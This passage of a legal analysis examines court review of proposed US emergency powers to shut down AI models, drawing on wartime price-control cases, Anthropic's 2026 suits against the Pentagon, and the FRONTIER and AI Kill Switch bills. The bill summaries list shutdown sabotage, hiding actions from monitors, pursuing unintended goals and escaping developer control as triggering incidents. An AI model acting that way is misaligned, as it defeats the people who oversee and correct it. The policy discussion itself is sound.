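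Unlike a gravel pit, which still has its gravel to sell after a 45-day closure, the developer cannot make those sales later, because customers have moved to other models and competitors have kept improving theirs.

The larger loss from complying also makes disobedience more attractive. Disobeying now has a lower expected cost than complying if the developer's chance of winning is above 30 percent, down from 60 percent, so even a developer with a fairly weak case has reason to keep its model running. To restore the 60 percent threshold, the legislature would have to raise the fine to $1.75 million a day, which would strengthen the developer's argument under *Ex parte Young*.

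If officials renew the order until day 180, a developer that obeys loses the whole $72 million. A court that later finds the order unlawful can only let the developer sell a model that customers have already replaced.

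## Exclusive courts and the bar on contesting an order later

Under a delay clause, a developer cannot argue that an order is unlawful until the government sues. Under an exclusive forum clause combined with a collateral bar, the developer loses that argument unless it sues first.

### Price control in wartime

Congress created the strictest American version in January 1942, less than two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Emergency Price Control Act let a federal Price Administrator fix maximum prices and rents across the country. A seller who thought a price regulation unlawful had to take these steps:

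1. File a protest with the Administrator within 60 days of the regulation, with written evidence.
2. Wait for a response. The Administrator had at least 30 days to grant the protest, deny it, or call for a hearing or more evidence.
3. After a denial, file a complaint within 30 days in the Emergency Court of Appeals, a new court of federal judges whom the Chief Justice selected. It could set aside a regulation that was unlawful, arbitrary or capricious.
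4. After losing there, ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The seller had to obey the regulation throughout. The Act barred the Emergency Court from suspending a regulation while it considered the case. Even a final judgment against the Administrator took effect only after 30 days, or later if the government sought Supreme Court review. No other court, federal or state, could consider whether a regulation was valid, even in a criminal trial. A seller who wilfully overcharged faced up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine.

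Congress feared that district judges would block a price ceiling in some places and enforce it in others while inflation took hold. The timetable was tolerable for regulations that might last years, but it would make review of a 45-day AI emergency order pointless. If the Administrator took 30 days to deny the protest and the court ruled on the day the complaint arrived, its judgment would take effect on day 60 at the earliest.

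The Supreme Court approved the exclusive forum first, in *Lockerty v. Phillips* (1943). New Jersey meat wholesalers had asked a district court to stop the government from prosecuting them under a price regulation. The justices unanimously held that Congress, because it controls the lower federal courts, could give one court the power to block these regulations and deny that power to the rest. They left open whether a defendant could still challenge a regulation at a criminal trial.

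### *Yakus* and the lost defence

That question reached the Court a year later. The government had charged Albert Yakus, a Massachusetts meat dealer, with selling beef above the maximum wholesale price. Yakus had never filed a protest but wanted to argue at trial that the regulation violated the Act and the Constitution. The trial judge refused to consider the argument. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three.

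Chief Justice Stone reasoned that Congress may punish someone for violating a regulation without letting them challenge it at trial, if they passed up "an adequate separate procedure" to contest it. He considered the protest and the Emergency Court adequate, even without interim relief. Courts had always been free to refuse a temporary injunction that would harm the public, and Congress could decide in advance that wartime inflation was a worse danger than making sellers obey a regulation that might be invalid.

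In *Yakus*, Stone did not decide whether a defendant could object that a regulation was unconstitutional on its face, or whether the government could convict someone who was still diligently pursuing a protest. *Yakus* therefore does not settle the case of a developer that petitions the right court on the first day, keeps its model running and is prosecuted before the court rules.

Justice Rutledge, joined by Justice Murphy, accepted that Congress could keep courts out of a dispute. "It is one thing for Congress to withhold jurisdiction," he wrote, but quite another to give a court a criminal case and tell it to convict without considering whether the law was valid. He also objected to splitting the trial. An administrator and a distant civil court would decide whether the regulation was lawful, largely on written evidence, and the jury would decide only whether the defendant had charged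 too much.

Rutledge's first objection is the stronger one, and it resembles the rule in *Klein* that Congress may withdraw a court's jurisdiction but may not dictate its conclusions. The majority's answer holds only if the defendant really could have obtained a ruling on the order earlier. In that case, the criminal court is only declining to reopen a question that belonged in another forum. Otherwise, it is helping to enforce an order that no judge has examined.

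Congress softened the scheme three months after *Yakus*. It dropped the 60-day limit on protests and let a defendant with a good excuse for not protesting raise an objection in the Emergency Court after the prosecution had begun.

### How later courts narrowed the rule

Courts soon began to ask what a bar covered and whether people had had a real opportunity to challenge the order earlier. In *Estep v. United States* (1946), two Jehovah's Witnesses who claimed exemption from the draft as ministers refused to join the army. The draft statute called the local boards' decisions "final" and provided no way to challenge them in court beforehand. The Supreme Court nevertheless let the men argue at their criminal trials that the boards had exceeded their jurisdiction.

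*Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978) concerned a clause much closer to those in modern regulatory statutes. The government prosecuted Adamo, a demolition company, for breaking federal rules on handling asbestos when it knocked down a building in Detroit. Under the Clean Air Act, a company had 30 days to challenge an "emission standard" in the D.C. Circuit and could not contest it later in an enforcement case. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Adamo could still argue that the asbestos rule was not an emission standard, and it agreed with Adamo because the rule told companies how to do the work instead of limiting what they released into the air.

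The hypothetical developer could cite *Adamo* against a collateral bar, as it could cite *Amgen* against a total bar, to argue that a ban on internal use is not the kind of order the clause protects. It could not use *Adamo* to argue that the testers had switched off the safeguards, because an order suspending release is still that kind of order even if it rests on a factual mistake. Drafters can also widen the clause to cover bans on internal use, as Congress did for asbestos when it brought work-practice rules within the Clean Air Act.

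Justice Powell joined the majority in *Adamo* but doubted that the bar was constitutional. He noted that *Yakus* rested on Congress's wartime powers, and he thought it unrealistic to expect small contractors around the country to read the *Federal Register* and sue in Washington within 30 days. His point about notice is more useful to a small company that learns months later that a general order covered its model than to a developer that receives a letter from the Administrator, because that developer cannot complain that it did not know about the order.

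In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court made an earlier opportunity for judicial review a constitutional minimum. The government had deported two Mexican men after a group hearing at which the immigration judge did not properly explain how they could seek relief or appeal. It later prosecuted them for re-entering the country, under a statute that did not let them contest the deportation orders. The Court held 5–4 that the government could not use the orders to prove the crime, because the defects in the hearing had deprived the men of judicial review. It distinguished *Yakus* as a wartime case and, "most significantly", as one in which another court could have provided adequate review.

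*Mendoza-Lopez* would protect a developer if the Administrator concealed the order's legal basis until the deadline had passed, or if the named court had no power to hear the objection. It would not protect a well-advised company that simply missed a 60-day deadline. Because the case concerned a criminal conviction, the government would also argue that civil fines call for less protection, although fines of $1 million a day could ruin a small developer.

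### *McLaughlin* and the need for express words

Many statutes name an exclusive court without mentioning later enforcement cases. One of them, the Hobbs Act, requires challenges to certain agencies' orders to be filed in the appeals courts within 60 days. For decades, several appeals courts read the Act as also barring challenges to those orders in later enforcement cases. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025).

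McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued over unsolicited advertising faxes on behalf of everyone who received them. While the suit was pending, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the statute on junk faxes did not cover faxes that arrive through an online service. The trial court thought the Hobbs Act required it to follow that ruling, which removed much of the class from the case. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the trial court should have interpreted the statute for itself.

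Justice Kavanaugh divided statutes into three groups. Some expressly bar a later challenge in an enforcement case, some expressly allow one, and some do neither. For the third group, the default rule is that the court may decide whether the agency interpreted the law correctly. The Hobbs Act gives appeals courts "exclusive jurisdiction" to "determine the validity" of an order, but Kavanaugh read this as covering only suits that attack the order directly. The 1942 price statute had similar wording, but it also forbade every other court to *consider* a regulation's validity, and the Hobbs Act has no such provision.

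Justice Kagan replied in dissent that a court in any kind of case determines an order's validity if it refuses to follow the order because it is legally wrong. Her reading also better serves the purpose of an exclusive forum because agencies and companies want to know after 60 days whether an order stands. Under the majority's rule, an order can survive its only direct challenge and still be rejected in a lawsuit ten years later.

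The wording of an AI statute now largely determines whether a developer that did not sue in time can still contest an order. Suppose the Administrator seeks $45 million in fines and the developer argues for the first time that the order exceeded the statute. If the statute only makes the D.C. Circuit's jurisdiction "exclusive", the developer can rely on *McLaughlin*. That argument might fail, because the government would answer that the case concerned an agency's general interpretation of a statute, not an order addressed to the company now resisting it. But if the statute also forbids courts to re-examine the order in an enforcement case, as the FRONTIER Act bill would for final orders, the developer has to show that the earlier opportunity for judicial review was inadequate.

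### Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

A forum clause can also divide one dispute between two courts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Secretary Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

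The formal designations, dated 3 March, rested on two statutes. The first, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), a company that receives notice of a "covered procurement action" under this section has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. A companion provision, section 1327, bars other judicial review of any "action taken under" section 4713. The second statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Defense Secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. The D.C. Circuit could not directly review the designation under section 3252, so Anthropic had to challenge it in a district court.

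Anthropic filed a petition in Washington and a lawsuit in San Francisco on 9 March, according to the page *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse's database of court cases.

| | Section 4713 | Section 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | D.C. Circuit | District court in San Francisco |
| Temporary relief | Refused on 8 April | Granted on 26 March |
| Decision on the merits | For the government, 25 September | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August |

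The exclusive forum clause created a problem even for Anthropic, which had sued in the right court and on time. In April the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address whether it had jurisdiction. The clause applies to "covered procurement actions", such as excluding a supplier from a contract, and the judges wanted to know whether the Department had already taken one against Anthropic or had only decided that it could. If the petition had been premature, Anthropic would have had to wait for a specific exclusion, and section 1327 would have barred it from every other court in the meantime.

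In June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reported that both sides told the D.C. Circuit it could still decide the case. Anthropic also filed a second petition, a sensible precaution because a new decision may start its own 60-day filing period, and the court joined it to the first. The court went on to decide the merits, which it could do only if it had jurisdiction. In San Francisco, the company could rely on the district court's general power to hear federal claims, and none of the headings in Judge Rita Lin's 59-page final order concerns jurisdiction.

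### Seventeen days and two hundred

Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other one. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because the company could not recover lost revenue even if it won. But the judges decided that the harm of interfering with the military's choice of AI supplier during an active conflict outweighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They did not predict who would win the case. A developer seeking a stay of an AI emergency order could cite the ruling on lost revenue, but the court would still weigh that harm against the government's interests.

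The government had also suggested that section 1327 deprived the court of the power to grant a stay. The D.C. Circuit did not decide this because it was denying a stay anyway. If the government is right, a clause that only names a court also forbids interim relief. That seems doubtful, since Congress expressly forbade such relief in the 1942 price statute.

The court sped up the case and heard argument in May, but its decision came 200 days after Anthropic petitioned, more than four times the length of a 45-day emergency order.

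### Opposite rulings on the same dispute

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing that the Fifth Amendment required. She also held that the designation violated section 3252 and was arbitrary and capricious. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. By the time of the judgment, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

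Lin thought the Department's conduct undermined that argument. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a step that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day the company received the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed its chief executive about the contract talks: "I think we are very close here." The government won only on a claim that Trump had exceeded presidential powers and on claims against agencies that had taken no relevant or lasting action.

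Judge Katsas, who had also written the *Changji* decision on export controls, rejected all of Anthropic's claims for the D.C. Circuit a month later. The difference comes partly from the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that this wording does not require hostile intent. Judge Henderson dissented on that point alone, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. She concluded that Congress was concerned with deceptive acts by "nefarious actors", not openly negotiated contract terms.

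The wording of the statutes cannot explain the disagreement over the Constitution. Lin found that the Department was punishing criticism, while Katsas found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. On due process, Lin saw no urgency that justified acting before a hearing, but Katsas considered prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards sufficient. Officials would surely cite Katsas's ruling to defend an AI emergency order.

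The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin found that in one such episode, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the version made for national security work. Katsas also relied on a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Department before it acted that the company did not object to that use.

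### What the split cost and what it saved

Anthropic had to litigate the same dispute in two courts, and each side won in one. Lin's judgment could not reopen the Department's supply chain to the company, because section 1327 barred the court from reviewing the section 4713 designation. The government's win in Washington did not restore the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, which Lin held no statute authorised.

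Resolving the conflict will take even longer. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from San Francisco, received an appeal against Lin's temporary order on 2 April, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). If the two appeals courts disagree about the Constitution, only the Supreme Court can settle the matter.

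The split also helped Anthropic. In San Francisco it could sue over the President's directive and the conduct of other agencies, add evidence to the government's record and obtain an order within weeks. It could not choose the court for its challenge to the designation, but under section 1327 it could still claim that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the statute and violated the Constitution. Against the June export order, three months later, it would have had only the constitutional claim and a much weaker claim that the government had exceeded the statute.

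Officials may notice that if Hegseth had used only section 4713 and issued no wider ban, Anthropic would have had little to challenge before Lin, and the D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay would have applied to the whole dispute.

Contractors that built products on Claude are in a worse position than Anthropic, because section 1327 gives parties the right to petition if they have received notice. A contractor without notice appears to have no court in which to challenge the designation. If the government later penalised it for using Claude on a military project, the bar on other judicial review would probably also prevent it from contesting the designation as a defence. *McLaughlin* would not help the contractor much against such explicit wording, but *Mendoza-Lopez* might, because the contractor, unlike Yakus, would never have had an earlier opportunity to bring a challenge.

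## The review clauses in the 2026 AI emergency bills

On 23 July 2026 members of the House introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary switch off an AI model. The FRONTIER Act combines a delay clause, an exclusive forum and a collateral bar. The AI Kill Switch Act (2026) is much simpler and lets a developer go to an appeals court almost at once. Congress had enacted neither by early December. No court has interpreted either bill, so the problems described below depend on a reading of the text that a judge might not share.

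### What the Commerce Secretary could order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a "frontier model", meaning one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

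- give help with a biological, cyber or similar weapon that is not publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or a user.

The bill defines the phrase more broadly than the word "imminent" suggests. The definition is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk to be near but not the harm. A Secretary could act against a dangerous ability that a model has today even if nobody seems likely to use it for a year. This makes the finding harder to challenge in any court.

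The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer should first get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but the Secretary can skip these steps by explaining in writing that the danger is too imminent. To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

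Both orders bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with the developer. A cloud company that kept hosting the model could therefore face fines, although only the developer can ask for a hearing.

### Forty-five days without a court

Subsection (k)(1) declares that a provisional order is not final agency action, which takes away ordinary APA review. It also provides, with one exception, that "no court shall have jurisdiction" to review or stay the order before a final order exists. That bar also rules out the narrow ultra vires claim that survives the export exemption.

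The developer instead gets a hearing at the Commerce Department. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a term the bill does not define. This duty has no exception for classified material, though the bill allows redactions in published orders and classified annexes in reports to Congress. Anthropic, which had to act on a "national security threat" without details, would have gained a great deal from such a hearing, although the Secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary decides the case.

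The slowest version of the timetable runs as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which the developer can challenge in court |
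| 55 | Last day for the court to set a schedule, if the developer sued on day 45 |
| 135 | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer should request its hearing immediately, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision. If the developer requests a hearing on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and by day 38 either the Secretary has issued a final order or the provisional order has lapsed. If the Secretary misses the 30-day deadline, the provisional order continues to day 45, but the Secretary cannot issue a final order, because the bill requires a decision on the request first.

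A developer that skips the hearing might get to court sooner, because the Secretary may issue a final order as soon as the ten days for requesting a hearing have passed. However, the Secretary does not have to act that quickly. A final order issued on day 11 would expire on day 101, while one issued on day 45 would expire on day 135, so waiting delays judicial review and extends the shutdown.

### Review of a final order

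Once an order is final, the developer can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must expedite the case "to the greatest possible extent", and the losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The bill sets no deadline for filing the first suit. Starting in a district court helps a developer that needs evidence from outside the official record.

Filing a suit does not suspend the order "unless the district court orders otherwise", which implies that a judge can grant a stay. But under the next paragraph, (k)(4), the court may "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" a final order only if it determines that the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges deciding on a stay normally consider whether the challenger is likely to win, but the bill, read literally, requires the judge to rule for the developer on the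 merits before granting one.

A developer would answer that a stay pending judgment would then be pointless, because the judge could set the order aside. That is probably the better reading, but a developer that lost the argument would face a serious delay. Judge Lin took 171 days to reach final judgment in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. A 90-day order would have lapsed or come up for renewal long before then. A renewal counts as a new final order for purposes of review, so the developer might also have to amend its suit every three months.

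Disobeying an order is dangerous throughout. The fine is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so defying a provisional order for all 45 days could cost $450 million. A developer that just reaches the bill's top size category, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, less than half the maximum daily fine. The largest companies could afford to pay, but their executives would worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation for anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs someone else to.

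### An order that lapses before anyone can sue

Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary never does, the text gives no court the power to review the provisional order, even after it has lapsed. A Secretary could therefore switch a model off for six weeks and let the order expire without ever defending it in court. A provisional order could have had the same effect as the June order, which lasted 18 days.

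The bill bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are "materially different". But the bar on judicial review covers the second order too, so a Secretary who exaggerated the difference could issue three provisional orders in a row and keep the model off for 135 days without issuing a final order that the developer could challenge. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days, but they would have no power to suspend it.

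The rescission procedure may offer a way around the bar. A developer can apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer in writing within 14 days. The developer could apply on day 1 and, if refused, sue on day 15, arguing that it was challenging the refusal and not the order. A court would probably reject this argument, because requiring the Secretary to lift a provisional order is hard to distinguish from setting that order aside.

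### Retaliation and the constitutional exception

The only exception to the bar, in (k)(7), preserves claims that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act" violates the Constitution. A developer with such a claim can sue immediately and ask for a stay. It can probably sue in its home district, because the exception overrides the whole subsection, including the exclusive forum clause, and refers to any "court of the United States".

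A retaliation claim fits this wording badly. If the Secretary suspends a model because the developer's chief executive criticised the administration, the developer is challenging one abuse of a valid power, not section 8 or the Secretary's office. The same is true of a developer that says the Secretary had time to give it notice and chose not to. By contrast, a claim that section 8 itself denies due process, because it bars access to the courts for up to 45 days, clearly falls within the exception.

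The developer could try to recast its complaint as a claim that section 8 is unconstitutional as applied to it. The government would reply that every unconstitutional order could be described that way, so allowing the claim would leave the bar with little effect in constitutional cases. Since the drafters listed some constitutional claims, they presumably meant to leave others out.

*Webster*'s requirement of an explicit bar is of limited help to the developer. Under *Elgin*, it applies only if a statute denies the claim any judicial review, and a judge on day 5 cannot know whether this one will. The developer can raise retaliation in a challenge to the final order if the Secretary issues one, but if the provisional order lapses, the statute will provide no review of the claim. On day 5, a judge would probably conclude that review was only delayed and dismiss the case. After a lapse, the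 developer would have a much stronger argument under *Webster*, but it could then win little more than a declaration, and only if it persuaded the court that the dispute was still live.

This gap matters because even supporters of such a power have warned of political favouritism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Rozenshtein quotes, has argued that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks, but with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The bill has several protections against arbitrary decisions, but its main protection against favouritism is a lawsuit that the Secretary can postpone and may be able to avoid.

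### The exclusivity clause

Subsection (l) makes section 8 "the exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law authorises such a restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. A restriction that breaks this rule is unenforceable. Under (l)(3), the developer can sue in the Washington district court for a declaration or an injunction without waiting for a final order.

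With this clause in force, Anthropic would have had a much stronger case against the June export order. It could have argued that officials were responding to a jailbreak that might help someone build a cyberweapon, that this was a catastrophic-risk ground, and that Commerce therefore had to use section 8. Changji Esquel failed because it could not point to a clear prohibition in the export statute, but Anthropic could have relied on the one in the FRONTIER Act.

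The government's reply shows how easily officials could avoid the clause. Exclusivity depends on the ground for the action, and Lutnick's stated grounds were emerging technology and the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Commerce could also argue that the danger was real but fell short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Officials would therefore be freer to use another power with fewer safeguards when the danger was less serious. The words "in whole or in substantial part" would let a court look for a second, unstated ground, but proving one takes evidence and time. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk would probably fall outside the clause, because that dispute concerned contract terms and trust.

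The clause also seems to conflict with the bar on early review. It covers any catastrophic-risk restriction "not taken in accordance with this section", which could include a provisional order that breaks section 8's rules. Suppose the Secretary issues a second provisional order on the same facts as the first. The developer would argue that (l)(3) lets it sue immediately, and that the presumption in favour of judicial review should settle any doubt. The government would point out that the only exception to (k)(1) is for the constitutional claims in (k)(7).

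A court could reconcile the two provisions by confining (l)(3) to actions that officials take outside section 8, such as export letters, and leaving defective provisional orders subject to the bar on review. This reading gives each provision some effect, and a court would probably adopt it. However, no court could then enforce the ban on repeated provisional orders until a final order was issued.

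### Enforcing an order that no court has examined

The Attorney General can sue to enforce either kind of order. Once the government shows that someone has violated an order or is about to, the court "shall issue" an injunction or similar order requiring compliance. The government need not prove irreparable harm. During the first 45 days, a judge might therefore have to enforce a provisional order that the same statute forbids any court to review. Justice Rutledge objected to much the same arrangement in *Yakus*.

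The text gives the developer an argument for challenging a provisional order in an enforcement case. The collateral bar, (k)(5), prevents a court in such a case from re-examining the validity of a *final* order, but it does not mention provisional ones. Under *McLaughlin*, a defendant can normally dispute an agency's reading of the law unless Congress has expressly said otherwise. The government would answer that (k)(1) already withdraws jurisdiction to "review" a provisional order, and that the APA treats a defence in an enforcement case as a form of judicial review.

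The developer's reading avoids a constitutional problem. A defendant facing fines or prison over a provisional order would have had no earlier chance to challenge it in court, which is the defect identified in *Mendoza-Lopez*. But this reading would, oddly, let a developer contest a hasty provisional order by disobeying it, but not the more carefully considered final order. The developer would also risk $10 million a day without the "sufficient cause" defence that helped save the hazardous-waste scheme in *General Electric*.

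The bar is easier to defend for final orders, because the developer can sue as soon as the order issues. But it applies in "an action under subsection (m)", and a court might hold that a criminal prosecution is not an "action", a word lawyers generally use for civil cases. A defendant could also argue that the exclusivity clause, which makes an order outside section 8's rules "unenforceable", provides a defence separate from the order's validity.

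### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other bill comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, order a developer to use that ability.

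The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Behaviour during structured testing does not count. Officials could not have used this power in June based only on Amazon's jailbreak report, because a report that people could misuse a model does not describe any of these incidents.

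| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Length of order | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | No limit stated |
| Agency review | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Reconsideration within five days, or automatic refusal |
| Court | Washington district court, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
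| Maximum fine | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |
| Prison | Up to ten years | None |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request does not pause the order. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the silence counts as a refusal, so the agency stage cannot last more than a week. The developer could also skip reconsideration and petition the D.C. Circuit on the first day. It should not do both at once, because that court held in *Clifton Power Corp. v. FERC* (2002) that a petition is premature while the same company's request for agency reconsideration is pending.

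This bill contains no bar on early review, no collateral bar and no special rule for stays. It doesn't make the D.C. Circuit's jurisdiction exclusive, though judges would probably infer under *Thunder Basin* that a developer has to file there. Its weakness is that the court need not expedite the case and the order has no expiry date. If the case moved at the pace of Anthropic's petition against the Pentagon, a developer would reach a court within days but still be waiting for a judgment six months later. The model would remain off during that time unless the court granted a stay.

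The Secretary can impose the $20 million daily fine after an agency hearing, without first suing in court. A developer could object, as Cornelius Burgess did against the FDIC, that this violates the right to a jury trial. When setting the amount, the Secretary must consider the developer's good-faith efforts to comply. The listed factors do not expressly include a good-faith belief that the order was unlawful, though the list ends with any other factor "that justice may require".

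### The four complaints under the two bills

Under the FRONTIER Act, the hypothetical developer could raise its factual complaint, that the testers had switched off the safeguards, sooner than its other complaints, but only at the agency. The agency process is generous to the developer, because the Secretary has the burden of proof and must lift an order once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also allow the model to run on the condition that particular safeguards are on.

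Anthropic argued in June that a rival's model can do the same thing. That argument is less certain to succeed. The bill counts help with a weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", which favours the developer. But it separately excludes information that people can find in a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival's chatbot does not count as a public source.

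The developer would have no *ultra vires complaint* on the original facts, because the bill expressly lets the Secretary restrict internal use. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have a different and very strong one, because test results suggesting that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon are not an incident that has occurred. The developer could raise that argument in the D.C. Circuit immediately.

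For the *speech complaint*, the two bills involve a tradeoff between speed and evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act provides an early hearing in an appeals court, but that court normally works from the agency's own record, and officials rarely write down that they are punishing criticism. Under the FRONTIER Act, a trial court could order the government to produce emails, but perhaps not until day 45, and possibly never.

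The *structural complaint* has the clearest path to court under the FRONTIER Act, which allows it from the first day, but it is also the weakest there because the bill's design mostly avoids the problem. The developer objected to an unconfirmed official, but the bill gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the Senate must confirm. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint, with power to make rules and license auditors. The Under Secretary can only advise on emergency orders.

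### Reactions and prospects

The FRONTIER Act sponsors' statements in Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) praise transparency, audits and a single national standard, but do not mention emergency orders or the courts. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supportive commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the emergency authority a "unique provision".

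After the June order, other writers set out what they wanted from a shutdown power. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, asked for written notice, a chance to respond, fixed timelines and "an appeals path". The FRONTIER Act provides most of these, but a provisional order can be appealed only to the official who issued it. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* called for Congress to set an evidentiary bar for emergency action, and for Commerce to restrict models only on a written finding from the government's own model evaluators. The bill partly does this by requiring a technical assessment before a final order if the Secretary has published methods for making one, but it never requires an assessment for a provisional order.

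Staffing could also affect review. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for providing so little for the office that would carry it out. An office without enough experts would struggle to hold a serious hearing within 30 days, so a developer would get a quick but poor decision or none at all.

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act have a more basic objection to the shutdown mechanisms it would require. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, urged Congress to reject the bill because these mechanisms would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s government plan for encryption with a built-in way for officials to listen in. Better judicial review would not answer this objection, since the mechanisms would create a weakness even if no Secretary ever issued an order.

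The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages from Obernolte and Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent systems. A developer fighting such a ban would mainly be challenging an act of Congress, which is the kind of claim *Johnson v. Robison* protects.

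LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted shutdown powers passed in the lame-duck session after the November elections. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

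## Ouster clauses in the United Kingdom: from Anisminic to Privacy International

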